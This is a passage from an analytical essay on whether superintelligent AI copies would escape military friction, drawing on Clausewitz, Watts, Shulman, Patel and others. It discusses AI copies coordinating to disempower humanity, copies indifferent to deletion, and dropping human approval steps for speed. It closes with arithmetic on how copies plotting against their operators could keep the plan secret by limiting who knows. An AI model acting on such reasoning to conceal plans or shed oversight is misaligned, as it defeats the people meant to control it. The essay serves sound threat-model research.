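These proofs also concern the software that agents worked on, and nobody has produced a comparable proof about how an agent will behave. A developer could still surround an agent with verified software, such as a gate that blocks every database deletion until a person approves it. Such a gate could have saved Jason Lemkin's database, however unreliable the agent was. It would not help with jobs such as choosing the next experiment or judging whether a report answers the right question, because nobody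 can completely specify success in a form a program can check. On those jobs, people still have to find most of the failures themselves, and each added nine of reliability makes the remaining failures about ten times rarer.

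## Would superintelligent copies escape the friction that slows human armies?

The argument that copies of a superintelligence would defeat human forces by escaping friction requires only that they have less of it than the people they fight. An army can make thousands of mistakes and still win if the enemy makes more of them or takes longer to recover. An airline, by contrast, needs a failure rate close to zero, because a crash is a disaster however badly other airlines do. Copies would probably avoid much of the friction that comes from tired, frightened and quarrelling people, but they would still have to deal with bad weather, missing information and an opponent trying to mislead them.

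### Clausewitz's account of friction

Clausewitz writes in *On War* that everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult. His first example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before night, which should be easy with fresh horses on a good road. But the traveller finds no horses at the next station, or only bad ones, then has to cross hills on poor roads in the dark, and is glad to arrive at all.

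An army has the same trouble on a larger scale. A battalion is supposed to carry out its commander's orders, but it consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. If each of 600 soldiers has a one in 1,000 chance of holding up a march, and these chances are independent, 45% of marches will be held up. Chance adds to the trouble. Fog can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can make a three-hour march take eight hours.

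Clausewitz groups these difficulties as danger, physical exertion, information and friction in a narrower sense, and calls their combined effect general friction. He knows of nothing that reduces it except experience of war. He compares a soldier with that experience to someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room. But no general can give an army this experience all at once, and peacetime exercises are a weak substitute.

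### Why friction might outlast human armies

In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004) argues that no technology will eliminate friction, because it has three lasting sources: the limits of human bodies and minds, the way information is spread over space and time, and the nonlinear dynamics of combat. Watts, a retired American air force officer, first published the argument in 1996, in a decade when some American commanders hoped that new sensors and computers would let them see everything on a battlefield.

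The limits of the human body have changed little since the American Civil War. The historian Douglas Southall Freeman wrote that men in the Confederate Army of Northern Virginia could stand almost anything for four days but nearly always cracked on the fifth. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition began to lose control of its ground offensive on the fourth night, when key commanders had hardly slept.

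Watts takes the point about information from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that no central planner can collect all the knowledge scattered through an economy, partly because people discover some of it only when they have to make a choice. In war, too, some facts don't exist yet when commanders need them. When the Gulf War ended, nobody could know whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to stop it from threatening Kuwait again, because that depended on what Saddam Hussein would later decide. The answer came in October 1994, when surviving units moved to threaten Kuwait.

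In a nonlinear system, a tiny initial difference can grow into a large difference in the result. Watts describes a computer model that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa built at RAND in 1991. It simulates a battle and has no random elements. Two sides, Blue and Red, wear each other down in proportion to their numbers. Each side calls for reinforcements when its losses or the balance of forces reach a set level, and withdraws when they get worse still.

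When Blue starts with 830 troops, Red does better the more troops it starts with, as one would expect. But when Blue starts with 500, Red wins with as few as 884 troops and loses with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes several times in between. If reinforcements arrive on a fixed schedule instead, these reversals generally disappear. The model contains no fear, fatigue or disobedience, so a battle between two armies of perfectly obedient machines could be just as hard to predict. However, Dewar and colleagues warned against assuming that real battles work like their model.

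Greater intelligence would help with this kind of unpredictability, but less than one might expect. If an error in a forecast starts at size e and doubles every D days, it reaches size A after

T = D × log₂(A/e)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten days, and measuring everything a thousand times more precisely would add only another ten. Acting quickly is often more useful than looking further ahead. If a force measures again and revises its plan every hour, the error grows by only 3% between plans, instead of doubling as it would with daily revisions.

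Watts gives good reasons to think that friction can't fall to zero, but has little evidence on how far it could fall. He judges that friction was about as large in the Gulf War as in Germany's attack on France in 1940, but admits that nobody has a general way to measure it. Both wars were also fought between human armies. Watts adds that denying these lasting sources of friction would require overturning the second law of thermodynamics, evolutionary biology and Gödel's theorems, among other things. Even if these results rule out a force with no friction, they don't rule out one with a hundredth as much as a human army.

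Gardner (2024) takes a similar view of newer technology in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*. Sensors, networks, autonomous systems and computers seem to reduce some kinds of friction, but they make others worse and may create new ones. Gardner expects friction to last as long as humans are involved in war, which leaves open what would happen if machines did the fighting and the planning.

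Military satellites suggest that superintelligent copies would still face some friction, even without crews who become tired or frightened. *Clausewitz in Space* (Carlson and Gurantz, 2022) identifies four sources of friction in satellite use: the space environment, the limits on how spacecraft can manoeuvre, the difficulty of gathering intelligence in space, and reliance on complex technology. People on the ground operate these satellites, so the example is imperfect, but none of the four sources would disappear if an AI took over.

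### The case that copies would escape

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that large human groups are inefficient partly because their members want different things. He expects a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid this problem.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, develops the idea for emulations, software models that behave like particular human brains. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and concentrating, start a copy from that saved state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards, so no copy would work long enough to tire. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.

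The same method could keep copies loyal. Before making copies, the operator would test the saved state exhaustively, put it through staged situations and examine its software. Replacing each copy after a short time would stop its values from drifting. Shulman suggests that a government could staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force" in this way.

All this requires copies that accept being deleted. Shulman thinks some people already have suitable values or beliefs. He mentions soldiers who would die for their country and people who would regard a copy made the night before as a continuation of themselves. Copies with such attitudes would also have little to fear in battle. In Shulman's example, a war that kills 90% of a population is a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a group of copies could treat the same loss as routine because it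 could replace the dead from saved states once it had new hardware.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) applies similar reasoning to companies run entirely by AI. A company could copy its best engineer, skill and judgement included, as many times as its computing power allowed. Copies of Google's chief executive could replace its 30,000 middle managers, and no copy would put its own career ahead of the company. The copies would exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, which Patel expects to produce "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

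Copying would give an army the experience that Clausewitz thought reduced friction but no general could provide. One experienced officer could become 10,000 overnight. But Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he thinks even a firm of copies would need profits and losses to keep its plans realistic.

Karnofsky's 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, relies more on numbers. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. If a population that large had human-like skills and wanted to disempower humanity, it would threaten civilization without being superintelligent. But Karnofsky assumes that the copies coordinate, so his argument about what they could do together gives no evidence that they would coordinate well.

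Having so many copies could even be a disadvantage. The military historian Martin van Creveld observes that friction tends to get worse as more people are involved. Several hundred million copies would be by far the largest force in history, so they would have to be much easier to coordinate than people to avoid this friction.

Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, expects a superintelligence to adjust to events so quickly that it would have no friction compared with humans. It still could never have perfect knowledge, because small gaps between its picture of the world and the world itself would keep growing.

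### Would copies be on the same side?

The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that copies would unite just because they are copies. Two copies want the same thing only if their goal doesn't depend on which copy has it. They are allies if both want the same country to win a war, but rivals if each wants to survive or gain resources for itself. Agents in 2026 also take much of their purpose from their instructions, so two companies can use copies of the same model to negotiate against each other.

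Shulman answers part of this objection. An emulation that cares equally about two future copies of itself has a reason to make them care equally about each other, since a fight between them would harm something it values. Competition could have the same effect, because groups whose members readily sacrifice for one another would produce more and could outbid groups of selfish copies for computing power.

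Systems from different companies might cooperate less easily. The LessWrong post *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* argues that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data, so more companies wouldn't guarantee opposing systems. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a future in which a few companies each run a million copies of one to three models, which he counts as roughly ten minds making almost all decisions. If that is right, cooperation would require agreement among about ten sets of values instead of millions.

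None of these replies shows that copies would share a goal, and Compagnoni gives a reason to doubt that they would be fearless. A conscious AI might value its own existence so highly that it treated almost any human activity as a threat. Better reliability wouldn't help, because a copy that pursued a selfish goal more reliably would be a more dangerous rival to the other copies.

### The same mind with different information

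Even copies that want the same thing can lose track of one another. Van Creveld gives the example of Waterloo in June 1815, when Napoleon's communications with Marshal Grouchy failed and Grouchy's corps spent the day of the battle marching to and fro without reaching it. A perfect copy of Napoleon in Grouchy's place would have had Napoleon's aims and judgement but still needed news of the battle.

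Copies begin to differ as soon as they read different things, as the pairs of agents in CooperBench did. Exchanging internal representations directly might prevent some misunderstandings, but someone or something would still have to decide what to send.

A million copies each producing 100,000 tokens a day would produce 100 billion in total, 100,000 times what the million-token context window of a leading model in 2026 can hold. A central copy would have to rely on summaries, which can leave out important details. Patel suggests that the central system could also learn from the others by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That might remove the bottleneck, but nobody has shown that it would preserve every important detail. Patel also notes that a firm might want to keep some limit on communication, because compressing information forces the sender to work out what is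 important.

Shulman's method of replacing copies creates a similar problem, because a new copy knows nothing its predecessor learned after the state was saved. If each copy lasts an hour and must spend six minutes reading its predecessor's notes, the force loses a tenth of its working time, and anything the notes omit is also lost. If copies last ten hours, the force loses only 1% of its time, but their values have ten times as long to drift. Shulman proposes saving new states after a copy has learned about its task, which would reduce the time lost but also preserve any drift so far.

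Copies have one advantage that human officers lack. When two copies lose contact, each can predict what the other will probably do by asking what it would do itself. This works only if they are consistent. Suppose two copies have the same information and must choose the same road. If each independently chooses the northern road 60% of the time and the southern road otherwise, they match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If each chooses the northern road 95% of the time, they match 90.5% of the time. Run-to-run variation therefore causes friction even when both roads are equally good. The copies could avoid it by agreeing on a rule in advance, as human officers do, but only for situations they had foreseen.

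### Friction that agents would bring with them

The agents of 2026 would bring a lot of friction, but most of their failures look fixable. Failures that every copy shares might last longer. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and the others can cover for them. If they all fail in the same situations, every copy fails at once on about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average failure rate is the same, but failing together is much more dangerous in a war. Human armies have some protection against this because their officers think differently from one another.

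An enemy could also look for such a shared weakness. Watts warns that armed forces that rely on digital networks become easier to deceive. A trick that deceives one copy may deceive them all. But the first copy to discover the trick can warn the rest almost immediately, whereas a human army may take months to retrain. Which effect matters more depends on whether any copy notices in time and whether the first deception does irreparable damage.

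Human control would add friction too. If an agent chooses an action in three seconds and a person takes five minutes to approve it, approval is 99% of the delay. Compagnoni cites military writers who expect commanders to see such control as a weakness because of this delay. A country that wanted its copies to act at full speed would be tempted to drop the approval step, and copies acting against human wishes wouldn't have one.

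### What copying and reliability would each remove

The table lists Watts's sources of friction, splitting some into narrower ones, and describes how copying a system and making it more reliable would affect each.

| Source of friction | Does copying remove it? | Does greater reliability remove it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Yes, if copies don't fear deletion | No | Loss of computers and weapons |
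| Exertion | Yes, for mental work | Partly, by improving work in long contexts | Limits of fuel, power and machinery |
| Rivalry and disloyalty | Only if copies share a goal | No | Conflicts between systems with different goals |
| Inexperience | Mostly, because copies start with the same skills | Partly | Situations that are new to every copy |
| Mistakes in carrying out orders | No, copies can repeat them | Mostly | Rare errors, perhaps shared by all copies |
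| Misunderstanding between units | Partly | Mostly | Jammed, slow or incomplete communication |
| Orders that don't serve their purpose | No | Partly | Choices that nobody has made |
| Uncertain information | No | Partly, through better inference | Facts that are hidden or don't exist yet |
| Chance and weather | No | No, but forecasts and replanning reduce the harm | Events that nobody can foresee |
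| Physical and political limits | No | No | Distance, supplies and limits on the use of force |
| The enemy's choices | No | Partly, through better prediction | An opponent who adapts and deceives |
| Nonlinear dynamics | No | Slightly, by extending forecasts | Small differences that grow |

Much of the case for copies would hold even if they were unreliable. Agents in 2026 make many mistakes, but they don't need sleep or years of training, and a company can start thousands of them in the time it takes to brief one new employee. Whether copies would be loyal is a separate question, which depends on their goals.

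Reliability matters most for carrying out orders and keeping units informed. Progress on both would remove much of the friction that Clausewitz saw in every part of the military machine. The objection that agents make mistakes is relevant here, but it holds only while they keep making them.

The friction that comes from weather, distance and the enemy doesn't depend on the quality of the force in the same way. A more capable force can prepare for these difficulties and respond to them better, but it can't stop them from arising. Superintelligent copies would therefore still face some friction, though this doesn't show that they would face more than people do.

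### Less friction than the opponent

Watts argues that the result of a battle depends on the difference between the two sides' friction. The coalition that won the Gulf War had a great deal of friction. On the second and third nights of the air campaign, low cloud spoiled more than half of the planned attacks by F-117 stealth aircraft. In the last days of the war, the coalition had still identified fewer than half of the sites in Iraq's nuclear programme. By the fourth day of the ground offensive, the coalition's commander didn't know where his leading forces were.

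But Iraq suffered far worse friction. It lost 33 aircraft in air combat, while its pilots are thought to have shot down one coalition fighter. Watts compares Iraq's ground forces to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's and sees the opponent's pieces only when they attack. Anyone who concluded from the coalition's mistakes that Iraq was safe would have been badly wrong.

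Copies might have a much larger advantage in speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes millions of instances working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow them down. Suppose moving a unit takes ten hours of planning and two hours of driving. Planning 100 times faster cuts the total from 12 hours to 2.1, so the unit can move nearly six times as often. If planning takes one hour and driving takes eleven, the same speedup only cuts the total to about 11 hours. Copies would therefore gain most in work such as hacking, where little has to move, and least in moving heavy equipment.

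Speed can make up for unreliability, but only if failures don't cost too much. Suppose a force takes v actions a day, each succeeds with probability s, and each failure undoes the benefit of c successes. Its net progress per day is

v × (s − c(1 − s))

| Force | No harm from a failure | A failure undoes one success | A failure undoes two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: 10 actions a day, 90% successful | 9 | 8 | 7 |
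| Copies: 100 actions a day, 60% successful | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| Copies: 100 actions a day, 80% successful | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The copies in the second row fail four times as often as the people, yet they make more progress unless each failure undoes too much work. When each failure undoes two successes, they destroy more than they achieve, and working faster makes this worse. With an 80% success rate, they stay well ahead of the people, although they still fail twice as often. Copies would need to be reliable enough for each action to do more good than harm on average, and fast or numerous enough to make up for failing more often. They wouldn't need anything close to the 99.9% or more that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want for unsupervised work with high stakes.

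These calculations leave out the opponent's efforts to add friction. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) describes how the fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd complained, in notes in his copy of *On War*, that Clausewitz thought about overcoming friction but not about increasing the enemy's. Garard replies that friction is a condition of fighting, not something a commander can unleash, though an adversary can create situations that produce more of it. People opposing a force of copies could jam its communications, feed it false information or cut the power to its data centres. A superintelligence could do much the same to them, and might be better at it.

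People could also understand what was happening and still lose. Watts points out that even perfect information is useless to a side that has no good options left. If copies controlled most of the computers, factories and weapons, people might have no way to respond, even if they still had better judgement or were more reliable.

A secret plan is more fragile than an open war because a single mistake can ruin it. Suppose 1,000 copies are preparing to act against their operators, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the plan away. If these chances are independent, the plan has only a 37% chance of staying secret. At one in a million per copy, that rises to 99.9%. The copies could also improve their odds by telling fewer copies about the plan. So agents' mistakes protect people more before a conflict than during one, provided that someone watches for them and acts on what they reveal.
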